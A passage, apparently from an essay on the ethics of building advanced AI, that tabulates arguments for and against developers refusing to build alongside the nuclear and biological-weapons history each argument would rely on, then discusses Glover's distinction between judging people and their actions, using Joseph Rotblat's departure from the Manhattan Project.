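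| The careful builder is the lesser evil | One would build a more dangerous version | Whether the rival had a programme of its own, though not how safe future AI would be |
| Refusing has good side effects | Some would follow the example | The Soviet response when the United States gave up biological weapons |
| If each side builds first, all of them race | They speed up in response | The Soviet response to Hiroshima and to Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb |
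| Builders should follow the rule they want others to follow | Nothing | None |
| Builders should not profit from other people's danger | Nothing | None |
| "Not through me" | Nothing | None |

The comparisons that Alexander and Pace use can show what someone should do if a rival is certain to continue, or if everyone could stop, but not which of these situations AI is in.

People who accept one of the last three arguments could refuse to build without studying any history, but they would need facts about rivals to know whether refusing would make anyone safer. Glover separates judging a person from judging their actions, so someone can admire Joseph Rotblat for leaving the Manhattan Project while accepting that his departure probably did not delay the bomb.
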